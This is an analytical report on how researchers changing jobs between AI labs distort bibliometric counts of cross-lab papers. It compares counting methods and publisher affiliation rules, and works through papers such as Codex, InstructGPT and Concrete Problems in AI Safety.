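# Researcher moves between AI labs and the counting of joint papers

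## What a paper with authors from several AI labs is taken to show

Most research papers in artificial intelligence begin by listing the authors and each author's employer or institution, called the printed affiliation. Two people who sign the same paper are co-authors. When their printed affiliations differ, researchers in bibliometrics, the statistical study of publications, count the paper as a link between the two institutions. This information is public, costs little to collect, and requires no interviews.

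In this report, a lab is a company, or a unit of a company, that develops frontier AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. A paper is cross-lab when the person counting assigns its authors to two or more labs. That person needs a dating rule, which sets the date used to determine each author's employer. Many people who count papers never state a rule and just copy the employers from the title page. This is still a dating rule, because the title page usually lists the employer each author had, or chose to print, when the paper was released.

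In an invented example, Ana, Ben and Carla publish a paper together. Ana and Ben list OpenAI as their affiliation, and Carla lists Anthropic. Counting by the title page gives one cross-lab paper. Counting pairs of people gives three pairs, two of which (Ana and Carla, Ben and Carla) are cross-lab. The title page doesn't show that Carla worked at OpenAI for the whole year in which the three ran their experiments, and joined Anthropic a month before the paper appeared. Nobody did any of the work at Anthropic. The printed affiliations are all accurate and the title-page count is still one, but counting by employer at the time of the experiments would give zero cross-lab papers.

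### Cooperation and spillover

People who cite such counts tend to draw one of two conclusions from them, and the two need different evidence.

A joint paper can be taken as evidence of institutional cooperation, meaning work that the labs themselves agreed to, announced or gave resources to. There is a practical reason to measure this in safety research. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) notes that work on how different companies' AI systems interact might require the companies to run tests together, which could raise antitrust concerns. It also notes that several leading companies already belong to the Frontier Model Forum, which exists to make cooperation on safety easier. If joint papers tracked such cooperation, outsiders could follow it without asking the companies.

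A joint paper is also taken to show knowledge spillover, the economists' term for useful knowledge passing from one organisation to another that did not pay its full cost. Labs worry about this. Delaney and colleagues observe that some safety research also makes AI systems more capable, so a company that publishes it may give competitors an advantage. But anyone can learn what is in a published paper by reading it. The additional spillover from a joint paper would be what co-authors learn from each other during the work but leave out of the paper, such as the failed runs, the working code, and a feel for what to try next.

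Labs can cooperate without much knowledge moving between them, and knowledge can move without the labs cooperating. Two labs could sign an agreement, pool computing power and produce a paper from which neither learns much. Two friends at rival labs could write up a weekend project and trade a lot of know-how without their employers knowing. Carla's paper involved no cooperation between OpenAI and Anthropic, but she arrived at Anthropic with whatever she had learned at OpenAI. Her paper is therefore not evidence of cooperation, though it might be reasonable evidence that knowledge moved.

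### Three kinds of cross-lab paper

The first question in sorting these cases is whether the authors worked at different labs during the project window, the period from the start of the work to the first public version of the paper. If they did, the second is whether they had shared an employer before.

A carried-over paper reports work its authors did at one lab and appears after one of them has moved to another. Carla's paper is an example. OpenAI's 2021 paper on Codex, its code-writing model, is a real case, since several of its authors had left for Anthropic by the time it came out.

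If Carla instead starts the project with Ana and Ben after she has left OpenAI and joined Anthropic, the result is a former-colleague paper. People at two labs are working together, so the count of one is correct. But they are probably collaborating more because all three used to work at OpenAI than because of anything either lab decided. If Carla had never shared an employer with Ana or Ben, the result would be a new-tie paper. Neither a recent move nor an old job explains a new tie, so these papers are the most interesting of the three kinds for anyone looking for contact between labs.

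None of these labels shows whether the labs themselves took part. Carla could have met Ana at a conference and written a new-tie paper with her in their spare time. Two labs might also put former colleagues in charge of a formal joint project because they already get along. Evidence of the labs' involvement has to come from elsewhere, such as an announcement, a contract, shared computing power, or staff time that managers approved. A lab that clears a paper for release has at least tolerated it, but hasn't necessarily agreed to a partnership.

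Real papers are harder to sort. Ten authors make 45 pairs, and some pairs may be old colleagues while others are strangers, so anyone counting has to classify each pair separately or say which pair determines how the whole paper is classified. People also change jobs partway through projects. A shared employer is a crude test of acquaintance, because two people who both once worked at Google may never have met. The title page doesn't help with any of these problems. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 research agenda, lists six authors with affiliations at Google Brain, OpenAI and two universities, but nobody could tell from the title page alone which kind of paper it is.

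### Full and fractional counting

How much one mover distorts the count depends on the counting method. Full counting gives every author, or every institution, a whole credit for the paper, while fractional counting divides one credit among them. Under full counting, Carla's paper counts as one paper each for OpenAI and Anthropic. Under fractional counting, if the three authors share the credit equally, OpenAI gets two thirds of a paper and Anthropic one third.

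Versions of fractional counting differ greatly in how they treat a single author who has moved between labs. *Field-normalized citation impact indicators and the choice of an appropriate counting method* (Waltman and van Eck, 2015) discusses a paper with ten authors, nine at one organisation and one at another. The table applies the different versions to this example, calling the organisations labs A and B, and adds first-author counting, which gives the whole paper to the first author's employer.

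| Counting method | Credit to lab A (nine authors) | Credit to lab B (one author) |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 1 | 1 |
| Fractional, equal shares per organisation | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Fractional, equal shares per author | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| First author only, lone author not first | 1 | 0 |
| First author only, lone author first | 0 | 1 |

Waltman and van Eck lean towards giving each author an equal share of the credit. When nine of a paper's ten authors are from one organisation and the tenth is from another, they concede that nobody knows what each organisation contributed without further information, but think it reasonable to assume that the one with nine authors did substantially more. If the tenth author did her share of the work at lab A before moving to lab B, lab B should get no credit. Equal shares per author would give it a tenth. First-author counting would correctly give it nothing if she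 is listed later, but would wrongly give it all the credit if she is listed first.

Counting links involves a similar choice. *Constructing bibliometric networks* (Perianes-Rodriguez, Waltman and van Eck, 2016) sets out a fractional scheme in which each pair of co-authors on a paper with *n* authors gets a weight of 1/(*n* − 1), whereas full counting gives each pair a weight of 1. One mover on an *n*-author paper therefore creates *n* − 1 cross-lab links under full counting. Under fractional counting, the weights of those links add up to 1, however many authors the paper has. The full and fractional totals are 9 and 1 for a ten-author paper, and 99 and 1 for a hundred-author paper.

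A few papers with long author lists can dominate a full count. Perianes-Rodriguez and colleagues took 1.28 million publications from 2014 by authors at 750 universities and removed the 702 that had more than 20 co-authoring universities. Those 702 were 0.05% of the publications but accounted for 62% of the links between universities. One publication with 151 universities produced 11,325 links. The same could happen in a small set of AI papers if a few very long author lists include people who have just changed jobs.

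The link formula may not reduce the error from a single mover, though, because its result depends on the units the counter chooses. If the units are labs, *n* is the number of labs, and a paper with two labs has a weight of 1/(2 − 1) = 1, the same as under full counting. The error then stays as large as before. Only a method that takes account of how many authors each lab has will shrink it.

Bibliometricians have not settled on one counting method. *Counting methods introduced into the bibliometric research literature 1970-2018* (2020) documents too many to divide simply into full and fractional counting. According to *A review of the literature on citation impact indicators* (2015), there is no general consensus on which of these two main methods to use, although most studies that compare them favour fractional counting, and they arguably measure different concepts. For the mover problem,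 fractional counting by author is clearly the safer choice, but it reduces the error without identifying which papers cause it. A researcher at lab B who collaborated with nine people at lab A gets the same 0.1 as a mover whose paper involved no collaboration between the labs.

### How recent studies assign papers to labs

Four recent studies of AI safety research show how people who count papers treat affiliations in practice, though none was designed to measure cooperation between pairs of labs.

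Delaney and colleagues collected 80 papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. A paper qualified if it appeared on one of the companies' websites or if its first author listed one of the companies as an affiliation. They wanted to know which safety topics the companies work on (31 of the 80 papers concern better use of human feedback), and they report no finding on joint work between companies. They acknowledge that the first-author test leaves out some relevant work to which DeepMind employees contributed. Under this test, only the first author's move can change how a paper is counted. If the first author moves, the paper can be counted under the new employer alone, unless the old one also has it on its website. The methods section gives no date for reading affiliations and describes no correction for moves. It does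 account for the merger of DeepMind with Google Brain in April 2023, by including Google Brain's work only from then on. A paper by one author from each of those groups would be a cross-lab paper before the merger and an internal one after it, even if neither author had moved.

In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) studied a larger set of papers, 1,178 on safety and reliability out of 9,439 on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025. They compared five companies with six American universities and divided credit for each paper equally among its authors, so a paper with four authors, two of them at OpenAI, gives OpenAI half a paper. Dividing credit this way cuts the companies' total from 383 safety and reliability papers to 255 and the universities' from 795 to 438.

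Strauss and colleagues found "surprisingly little co-authorship" between the companies and the universities. In the same footnote they remark that academics constantly move to company labs and back, but their methods don't include a rule for dating affiliations or adjust for these moves. They assign each author only one institution, so an author who lists both an old and a new employer is counted under only one. When a paper has both a preprint and a peer-reviewed version, they generally keep the peer-reviewed one, which usually comes out later and gives authors more time to change jobs and update the title page.

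The mover problem disappears if the counter ignores employers. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, did this with 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They used keywords to label papers and authors as safety, ethics or mixed, and drew links between individual authors, leaving out anyone with a single paper. By their measure, 83.1% of collaborations stay within one community. A job change cannot create a false link in this network because each author is the same node wherever they work. But the network contains no labs, so it cannot be used to tell whether labs cooperate. Roytburg and Miller treat co-authorship as a proxy for active collaboration, a strong signal of direct partnership that misses other kinds of intellectual exchange.

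Movers are most visible in a network that a group of social science PhD students built by hand and posted online for comment. It covers 200 safety papers from 2015 to 2025, with 1,815 authors at 363 institutions. The students drew one version with people as the points and another with institutions. In the institutional version, a paper with *a* authors at one institution and *b* at another adds a link of weight ln(1 + *a* × *b*). For a paper with ten authors, an even split gives a weight of about 3.3 and a nine-to-one split about 2.3, so a lone mover still produces about 70% of the link that five authors at each institution would.

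Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind have more papers in this collection than any other institution, but they rank well below the elite universities on a measure of how well connected an institution's partners are. The students conclude that the labs are rather insular. Job changes probably do not threaten that conclusion, because carried-over papers add links that should not be there, and the labs look insular even with those links included. (A move can also hide a real joint paper, if one co-author joins the other's lab before publication, so this is not certain.)

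Job moves may affect their other main finding more. Fewer than 10% of the authors have different affiliations on different papers, yet these people make up over 60% of the top quarter of authors by betweenness, a measure of how often someone lies on the shortest path between two others. Most of them changed jobs in mid-career. The students' method notes give no date for affiliations and no adjustment for moves, so readers can't tell how many of the links between institutions come from someone who did the work at one institution and published it from another.

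## How a change of job makes one lab's paper look joint

Papers appear months after the work is done, and their authors can change jobs during this publication lag. The total error in a count of joint papers depends on how often researchers move, but an example with one researcher and one paper is enough to show how the error arises.

### From first experiment to final version

Suppose Carla, Ana and Ben, from the earlier example, run their experiments from January to December, and Carla joins Anthropic the following month. Until she leaves OpenAI, their paper could list only OpenAI as her affiliation.

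The paper is not out yet, and the draft probably still needs work. If Carla corrects a figure or rewrites a paragraph after moving to Anthropic, a small part of the work takes place there, though few people would call the paper Anthropic research.

In February the three post a preprint, a public version that comes out before peer review. No journal's policy on affiliations applies to it, so the authors and their employers decide what to print. They can list Carla under OpenAI, Anthropic, or both, and they can add a note naming her other employer or the place where she did the work. All of these would be truthful, but a program that reads only the printed affiliations would count the paper as cross-lab in some cases and not in others.

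Under Cambridge University Press' *Author affiliations* policy, authors' affiliations lock when they submit a paper to a journal, and they have to request any later change. Carla's new job would come too late for a paper submitted in December, but not for one submitted in February.

After a conference accepts a paper, its authors send in a final "camera-ready" version. NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, told authors in 2025 that they could reorder the names at this stage but not add or remove any. That guidance doesn't cover affiliations. If authors can still edit them, the final version may show moves that came after the preprint. Ben might have left OpenAI by then too. Two people counting the same paper could therefore get different results if one used the preprint and the other the conference version.

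Affiliations rarely change after publication. Palgrave Macmillan's *Editorial Policies* rule out updating addresses once an article is out, and Cambridge University Press generally requires a linked correction notice for a change. If Carla moves again, the paper will still show whichever employer she gave at the time.

### Codex, July 2021

OpenAI's Codex paper is a good example because its title page contains both the misleading affiliations and the information needed to correct them. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) has 58 authors, with their employers given in footnotes. The footnotes list 53 at OpenAI, four at Anthropic (Jared Kaplan, Nicholas Joseph, Dario Amodei and Sam McCandlish) and one, Heidy Khlaaf, at Zipline, a drone-delivery company. The note "Work performed while at OpenAI" follows both the Anthropic and Zipline addresses.

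The dates support the note. Chen and colleagues collected their training data in May 2020, before Anthropic existed. OpenAI (2020) announced on 29 December that Amodei, its vice president of research, was leaving, and that he and "a handful of OpenAI colleagues" were planning a new project. Amodei had told the staff earlier that month. Anthropic dates its founding to the beginning of 2021.

The evidence on the others is weaker. In the forum thread *Dario Amodei leaves OpenAI*, commenters passed on a report that McCandlish had also left, and one inferred from LinkedIn that Joseph had apparently left in January. For Kaplan, the closest available evidence is the founding date. Roughly seven months passed between the data collection and the announcement of Amodei's departure, and a little over six more before the paper came out on 7 July 2021.

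Work on the paper continued after the founders left. Chen and colleagues compare Codex with GPT-Neo and GPT-J, which they cite to 2021, and report results on coding problems that other researchers introduced that year, so people at OpenAI must have run some of the experiments after Amodei had gone. For about half a year of the project, some authors worked at a different lab from the rest. Someone who looked only at employers during that period might conclude that OpenAI and Anthropic staff had worked on Codex together. If the note is accurate, they did not, because the leavers did their part while at OpenAI. Outsiders can't verify the note, but nothing in the dates contradicts it.

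A program that collects affiliations would use each author's number to look up an institution and save its name. If it discards the sentence after the address, it pairs each of the 53 OpenAI authors with each of the four Anthropic authors and records 53 × 4 = 212 links between the labs, about 13% of the paper's 1,653 pairs of authors. It also records 53 links between OpenAI and Zipline and four between Anthropic and Zipline, for a total of 269 links between organisations, even though all the authors did the work at one organisation.

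For comparison, a ten-author paper on which five people from each lab actually worked together produces 25 links. It would take nine such papers to outweigh Codex in a full count of pairs. The logarithmic formula from the students' network narrows the gap but still gives Codex more weight, about 5.4 against 3.3 for the real joint paper.

Some counting methods distort credit for the paper itself less. If each author gets an equal share, Anthropic receives 4/58 of a paper, or about 0.07, and OpenAI receives 53/58. If each organisation gets an equal share, Anthropic receives a third. Full counting gives it a whole paper.

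First-author counting correctly gives Anthropic no credit, but partly by luck. Kaplan is one of six authors whom Chen and colleagues mark as equal contributors, and he happens to be listed sixth.

The false links come from people who had worked together at OpenAI and then stopped, but a reader could also easily mistake them for signs of cooperation between the two companies. When Amodei left, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that he looked forward to "a collaborative relationship with them for years to come", as OpenAI reported. A reader who had seen that statement and found 212 links between the companies half a year later might reasonably think that the relationship had begun.

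The paper's release date affected which affiliations its title page could show. If OpenAI had released it in the first days of January 2021, the authors could hardly have listed Anthropic, since the announcement had called the company only "a new project" and people in the forum thread were asking what it was. The company had a public name by 28 May, when Anthropic (2021) announced that it had raised $124 million. That funding announcement lists GPT-3 and *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* among the research that its team had "previously conducted", although both are older than the company. This is a normal way to describe a team's experience, but it would be a mistake to count the listed work as Anthropic papers.

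Whether Codex counts as a joint paper can depend on which web page is used. OpenAI's website lists Chen and colleagues by name, without affiliations or notes. Someone who assigns papers to labs by the company website they appear on, as Delaney and colleagues did for part of their collection, would assign Codex to OpenAI and record no link to another lab.

### The same kind of move on other title pages

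OpenAI's paper on InstructGPT, its version of GPT-3 trained with human feedback to follow instructions, also includes people who had left the company. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) lists only OpenAI beneath its 20 authors' names. A footnote states that Amanda Askell and Paul Christiano did their work while at OpenAI, and gives their new affiliations as Anthropic for Askell and the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, for Christiano.

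A program that reads only the main affiliation correctly finds no cross-lab links here. With the Codex layout, it would have found 18 between OpenAI and Anthropic, one for each author still listed under OpenAI. Neither layout hides anything from a human reader. A program that searches the whole first page for company names could still find a false link, because the word "Anthropic" is in the footnote.

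Two labs' research can be connected even when the count of joint papers is zero. Ouyang and colleagues take their description of a good model as helpful, honest and harmless from a 2021 paper whose first author, Askell, was by then at Anthropic. So one of Anthropic's ideas reached OpenAI's paper through a published article that anyone could have cited. The evidence is in the references, which someone counting affiliations would not check.

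*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) is OpenAI's June 2024 paper on sparse autoencoders, a method for finding interpretable features inside a language model. It lists nine authors, all under OpenAI. Two of them, Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, had led the company's Superalignment team, which worked on long-term risks from AI, but had left by the time the paper came out. Goldman and Kahn (2024) reported Leike's resignation on 17 May in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*. Bloomberg reported on 28 May that he was joining Anthropic, in *Ex-OpenAI Safety Leader Leike to Join Rival Anthropic* (2024).

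In the paper's footnotes, Gao and colleagues describe who contributed what and say that the Superalignment Interpretability team carried out the project. They don't mention that Leike or Sutskever had left, or that OpenAI had since dissolved the team the two men led. They presented the conference version in April 2025, almost a year after Leike's departure. It still lists everyone's affiliation as OpenAI and has no note about the departures.

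Of the three OpenAI title pages, this is the least likely to be miscounted as joint work, because it lists only the lab where the research took place. But it can mislead anyone who uses papers to reconstruct careers. The conference version suggests that Leike still worked at OpenAI in April 2025. If his next paper listed Anthropic, a program would date his move about a year late, and any corrections based on that date would also be wrong. Employment databases can supply a better date, but they have their own problems.

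### Interns

An intern can have two affiliations from the first day of a project. *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models*, Google's 2021 study of code-writing models, lists 11 authors under Google Research. According to a footnote, one of them, Maxwell Nye, was affiliated with MIT and did the work during an internship at Google. If the page had listed him under MIT, a program would have recorded ten links between Google and the university, one for each of his co-authors.

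According to the statement of contributions in the paper by Austin and colleagues, Nye wrote most of the code for the experiments that tested whether a model could predict a program's output. He also ran those experiments and wrote the part of the paper about them.

The right count is harder to determine here than for Codex. None of the Codex authors had joined Anthropic when they did their part of the work, but Nye belonged to MIT throughout. A student intern may bring ideas from a university group and take others back, so counting ten links might exaggerate the contact between Google and MIT, while counting zero understates it.

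The choice could affect findings about co-authorship between companies and universities. Strauss and colleagues found little of it, and they assigned each author a single institution. If many interns appear only under the company, as Nye does, their data will miss some of the contact between companies and universities. If interns appear under their universities instead, summer jobs will look like joint projects.

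The table shows how much the printed affiliations affect whether these four papers look joint. The last column assumes that none of the other authors had moved. For the sparse-autoencoder paper, it also excludes Sutskever from the OpenAI group because he had already left.

| Paper | Link in question | Pairs, as printed | Pairs, by place of work | Pairs, by later or home employer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
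| Codex, Chen and colleagues | OpenAI–Anthropic | 212 | 0 | 212 |
| InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues | OpenAI–Anthropic | 0 | 0 | 18 |
| Sparse autoencoders, Gao and colleagues | OpenAI–Anthropic | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| Program synthesis, Austin and colleagues | Google–MIT | 0 | 0 | 10 |

Reading the notes would fix the Codex count, but a simple text search for one phrase could easily miss some of them because their wording varies. The Codex note has "work performed while at", the InstructGPT note has "work done while at", and Nye's note about his Google internship has "did this work while interning at".

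### What publishers ask for

Publishers disagree about which employer an author who has changed jobs should list. Cambridge University Press wants the institution where the authors did the research, or one that supported or approved it. Authors who changed jobs after doing the research but before submitting it may add their current employer, but the publisher prefers that they name it in the acknowledgements.

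Palgrave Macmillan, part of Springer Nature, asks authors to list the institution where they did most of their work as their primary affiliation, and lets them add a current address. The Nature journals have the same rule, according to guidance from the University of Edinburgh (2025). The university tells authors who move before acceptance to keep the institution where they did the research as their affiliation and put the new one in a footnote, unless the journal has its own rule.

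IOP Publishing's *Affiliations* guidance, by contrast, calls for all authors' current affiliations and suggests using the acknowledgements to explain that some or all of the work was done elsewhere. Carla could therefore follow both publishers' rules and appear under OpenAI in a Cambridge journal and under Anthropic in an IOP one. A program that compared the two journals would find a difference in how much the labs work together, even though only the publishers' instructions differed.

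These rules vary because an affiliation has several uses. Cambridge University Press says that the institution shares accountability for the research with the authors, and that affiliations help the publisher check claims about funding. The corresponding author's affiliation also determines whether the paper qualifies for a discount on publication fees. The first two uses are reasons to list the institution where the work was done.

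An affiliation also helps readers find the author, and the current employer is better for that. IOP Publishing asks for current affiliations and correct e-mail addresses in the same sentence, which suggests that contact is at least part of the reason for its rule. Printing the new employer also shows when an author of a paper about one company's model now works for a competitor, which readers may want to know. A footnote can give the same information without changing the main affiliation.

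The place-of-work rules also leave room for judgement. An author who did 60% of the work at one lab and 40% at the next has a clear primary affiliation under Palgrave Macmillan's rule. Under Cambridge's rule she could list both, and even a lab that only gave her time to finish the paper might count as having supported it. If a program counts each address as a separate institution, a paper she wrote alone would look like a joint paper between two labs.

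Journal rules have limited influence on AI papers, since many appear first as preprints and then at conferences. The 2026 NeurIPS formatting instructions let authors use a footnote for further information, such as a web page or an "alternative address". The InstructGPT paper used a footnote in much this way at the 2022 conference.

OpenAI's own papers don't follow one pattern either. Codex lists the new employers of people who had left, while InstructGPT and the sparse-autoencoder paper list OpenAI for everyone. If OpenAI had a rule about this, either it changed after 2021 or its authors did not always follow it. Page design may have played a part. Codex has a numbered list of employers, so adding Anthropic took only one more line. InstructGPT has a block of names above a single employer, so a footnote was the easier place for exceptions. A fall in the number of links between OpenAI and Anthropic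 from 2021 to 2022 could therefore come from a difference in layout alone.

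## The 2016 paper "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" and its six authors

When *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) came out, its authors worked at two different labs, and both labs announced it as a collaboration. Readers today may think it resembles the Codex paper, because two of its six authors later helped to found Anthropic and a third later worked there. The Codex paper looked joint because four of its authors had moved to Anthropic before it came out.

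The paper reviews earlier work and sets out a research agenda. It is about accidents, which the authors define as unintended and harmful behaviour that results from poor design of an AI system. They illustrate five problems with an office-cleaning robot. The robot might knock over a vase in its way, or cover a mess so that it no longer sees the mess. It can't ask people about every object it might throw away, so it has to guess from limited feedback. While it is still learning, it might put a wet mop in an electrical socket, and what it learns in an office might be dangerous on a factory floor. The authors suggest experiments for each problem. A later critique, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024), describes the 2016 paper as a commonly cited taxonomy that surveys 170 papers.

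### The title page and the two announcements

The title page lists Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Dan Mané at Google Brain, then one of Google's AI research groups. It lists John Schulman at OpenAI, Jacob Steinhardt at Stanford and Paul Christiano at UC Berkeley. A note marks Amodei and Olah as equal contributors.

The six authors form 15 pairs, three of which link two labs by pairing Schulman with each of the Google authors. If the authors share credit equally, Google receives half, OpenAI a sixth, and the two universities together a third.

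OpenAI's *Concrete AI safety problems* (2016) went online on 21 June, the day the paper appeared. It credits Google Brain researchers with leading the work, calls the paper a "cross-institutional collaboration" and asks readers to get in touch about collaborating on future papers. A day later, in *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, Olah (2016) described the paper on Google's research blog as a collaboration among scientists at Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley. He also wanted more such work with other research groups.

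"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" counts as institutional cooperation because the labs themselves announced it as joint work. The announcements are much better evidence of that cooperation than the title page, which would have looked the same if Schulman had helped in his spare time.

The cooperation was probably light, though. Neither post mentions a formal agreement, shared computing power or a joint budget, and a review that lists open problems needs little of any of these. The idea also seems to have come from two researchers rather than their managers. Coconote's *Exploring AI Development and Safety* is a machine transcript, without speakers' names, of a conversation among Anthropic's founders. One speaker, evidently Amodei, recalls that he and Olah started writing at Google while he was putting off another project. Another, evidently Olah, remembers the paper as a somewhat political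 project. He recalls that many researchers did not take safety seriously at the time, and that he wanted credible people from different institutions to sign a list of problems they all found reasonable. He says he spent a long time talking to about 20 researchers at Google Brain to build support for publishing it.

If Olah's memory is right, one aim of the project was to have a mix of institutions on the title page. This makes the affiliations a weaker guide to how much work each author did, since an author might have been invited partly for his credibility. Amodei gave a more ordinary account two months after publication, in an interview with Conn (2016, *Transcript*). He said that the authors found they shared a general view of the subject, worked together and spent a lot of time on the paper. The two accounts are compatible, since people can choose co-authors for their standing and still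 get real work out of them.

The transcript of that interview has misplaced commas, so Christiano appears to come from Stanford and Steinhardt from OpenAI. Someone relying on it for affiliations would still count three links between Google and OpenAI, but would attribute them to Steinhardt instead of Schulman.

### Colleagues, acquaintances or strangers

All three links between the labs involve Schulman, so the type of cross-lab paper depends on whether he had previously shared an employer with Amodei, Olah or Mané. Conn (2015), in *OpenAI Announced*, reproduces the December 2015 press release that names Schulman as one of OpenAI's founding members. Amodei told Conn that he had worked at Baidu and Google before joining OpenAI, and that Schulman was already there when he joined. None of these accounts mentions an employer that Schulman had previously shared with the Google authors. The paper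 therefore best fits the description of a new-tie paper, and it clearly isn't a carried-over paper.

New ties of this kind can link people who already know each other. *Timeline of OpenAI*, a chronology on a public wiki, places Amodei, Olah and Christiano at a dinner in Menlo Park around July 2015, where Sam Altman wanted to discuss starting an organisation for AI research. Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, who later helped found OpenAI, were also there. Two of the three Google authors therefore knew some of the people who would run OpenAI about half a year before it existed, a connection that a count based on past employers would miss.

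The acknowledgements show more contact than the author list does. Amodei and colleagues thank Sutskever, by then OpenAI's research director, and Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, for detailed feedback. They also thank Brockman, Wojciech Zaremba and Ian Goodfellow, all at OpenAI in June 2016, for discussions and comments. A count of co-authors leaves out all five, although some of them may have influenced the paper as much as a minor author would.

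### Christiano's second employer

The title page lists Christiano only at Berkeley, leaving out his work at OpenAI. OpenAI welcomed him to its team in Brockman's *Team update*, which described him as a PhD student at Berkeley. The post is undated, but Plushcap's *OpenAI on HN*, a list of OpenAI posts shared on the forum Hacker News, has an OpenAI team update under 25 May 2016, four weeks before the paper came out. Christiano and Brockman then wrote OpenAI's announcement of the paper, using "we" to describe what OpenAI had done.

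According to the paper's acknowledgements, a grant from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, supported Christiano, and he did a minority of his work as a contractor for Theiss Research and at OpenAI. He was an intern at OpenAI in 2016, and OpenAI's *Team update* of January 2017 lists him among the former interns who had joined full-time.

Berkeley is the better choice for a counter who can give Christiano only one affiliation, because he did most of his share of the work outside OpenAI. Counting him as an OpenAI author instead gives each of the three Google authors a second link to OpenAI, which doubles the total for June 2016 from three to six. Neither total is absurd, but a counter who reports three should say that part-time work and internships don't count.

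### Did Amodei join OpenAI before the revised version?

The revised version of "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", posted on 25 July 2016, still lists Amodei at Google Brain. He moved to OpenAI at about that time, so the revised title page may already have been out of date.

*Timeline of OpenAI* dates Amodei's arrival at OpenAI to July 2016, without giving a day. On 28 July, three days after the paper was revised, OpenAI published *Special projects* (Sutskever, Amodei and Altman, 2016), which invited machine-learning experts to apply to work on four problems. OpenAI's *Team update August* introduces Amodei as a new staff member who had previously worked at Google Brain. Plushcap lists a team update under 16 August. Popular Science's *Elon Musk’s OpenAI Continues To Poach Talent* reported the same round of hires and mentioned the paper as one of his credentials. Future of Life Institute's *Concrete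 Problems in AI Safety with Dario Amodei and Seth Baum*, dated 30 August 2016, describes him as someone "who now works with OpenAI".

When he left in December 2020, OpenAI thanked him for his contributions over "the past four and a half years", which would mean he started at about the end of June 2016. But OpenAI also said in the same announcement that he had been with the company for nearly five years, so these figures are too imprecise to settle a difference of a few days.

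This evidence doesn't establish the order for certain, but he had probably joined before 25 July. Otherwise he must have started within the next three days, or helped to write a recruitment post in OpenAI's name before he worked there. Either is possible, since people who have accepted a job sometimes begin helping early. If he had already joined, the revised version kept the employer where he had done the work, as Cambridge University Press asks its authors to do. If he hadn't, it listed his current employer.

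The answer doesn't change what kind of paper this is, because the project window closed on 21 June, when the first version came out. But if the authors had changed Amodei's affiliation to OpenAI in July, the second version's title page would have shown two people at each lab and four links between them instead of three, even though no one had done any more work together.

### Where the authors went next

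Amodei stayed at OpenAI until the end of 2020. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Daniela and Dario Amodei on Anthropic*, he was one of seven people who moved together to start Anthropic. He is still its chief executive.

Olah took the same route but started later. In Coconote's transcript of the founders' conversation, he recalls sitting at the desk next to Amodei's at Google Brain and then working with the others at OpenAI. He doesn't say when he moved to OpenAI, but it appears to have been in 2018. Commenters in *Dario Amodei leaves OpenAI* reported that Olah was leaving too, and he became one of Anthropic's founders.

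Christiano worked full-time at OpenAI from January 2017. A commenter in the same thread wrote that he had announced his departure, and according to *Talk:Timeline of OpenAI*, the chronology's discussion page, he left at around the same time as Amodei and started the Alignment Research Center. He did not join Anthropic. In April 2024 the US Commerce Department appointed him head of AI safety at its AI Safety Institute.

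Schulman stayed at OpenAI much longer. *Only 4 of OpenAI's 11 Founders Are Still With the Company* (2024) lists him as still there in July 2024. He had taken charge of alignment science, research on making AI systems do what people intend, after Jan Leike left in May. Schulman announced his move to Anthropic in August 2024. He left Anthropic in February 2025 and became chief scientist of Thinking Machines Lab, a new company led by OpenAI's former technology chief, Mira Murati.

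Steinhardt finished his doctorate at Stanford and later became a professor at Berkeley. Mané appears to have left Google in 2018 to work on SourceCred, an open-source project. His move is the least certain of those that affect the count.

### One paper at eight dates

The table shows where the six authors worked on eight possible dates for the count, regardless of the affiliations on the title page. It leaves out authors who were not at a lab on a given date, and it counts Christiano under Berkeley until he joined OpenAI full-time.

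| Date of reading | Google | OpenAI | Anthropic | Thinking Machines | Pairs linking two labs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2016 | Amodei, Olah, Mané | Schulman | – | – | 3 Google–OpenAI |
| September 2016 | Olah, Mané | Amodei, Schulman | – | – | 4 Google–OpenAI |
| January 2018 | Olah, Mané | Amodei, Christiano, Schulman | – | – | 6 Google–OpenAI |
| Mid-2020 | – | Amodei, Olah, Christiano, Schulman | – | – | 0 |
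| 2022 | – | Schulman | Amodei, Olah | – | 2 Anthropic–OpenAI |
| October 2024 | – | – | Amodei, Olah, Schulman | – | 0 |
| March 2025 | – | – | Amodei, Olah | Schulman | 2 Anthropic–Thinking Machines |
| October 2026, if nobody has moved again | – | – | Amodei, Olah | Schulman | 2 Anthropic–Thinking Machines |

The count is wrong within three months of publication, with three of the 15 pairs misclassified in September 2016. It includes links from Amodei to Olah and Mané, which are false because all three wrote the paper at Google Brain. It omits his real link to Schulman because both men now work at OpenAI. With two false links added and one real link lost, the total is only one higher than in June, so comparing the totals hides most of the error.

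By January 2018 Christiano has also moved, and the count has doubled to six links. Only two of them, Schulman's with Olah and with Mané, match the title page. Two others connect Christiano to the Google authors, and these are at least partly defensible because he had spent time at OpenAI. The remaining two falsely link Amodei to his former colleagues.

In mid-2020, four of the six authors worked at OpenAI and none at Google. Counted by those affiliations, "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" no longer links the two labs. It looks like an OpenAI project with some help from a university, although OpenAI itself described it as led by Google Brain.

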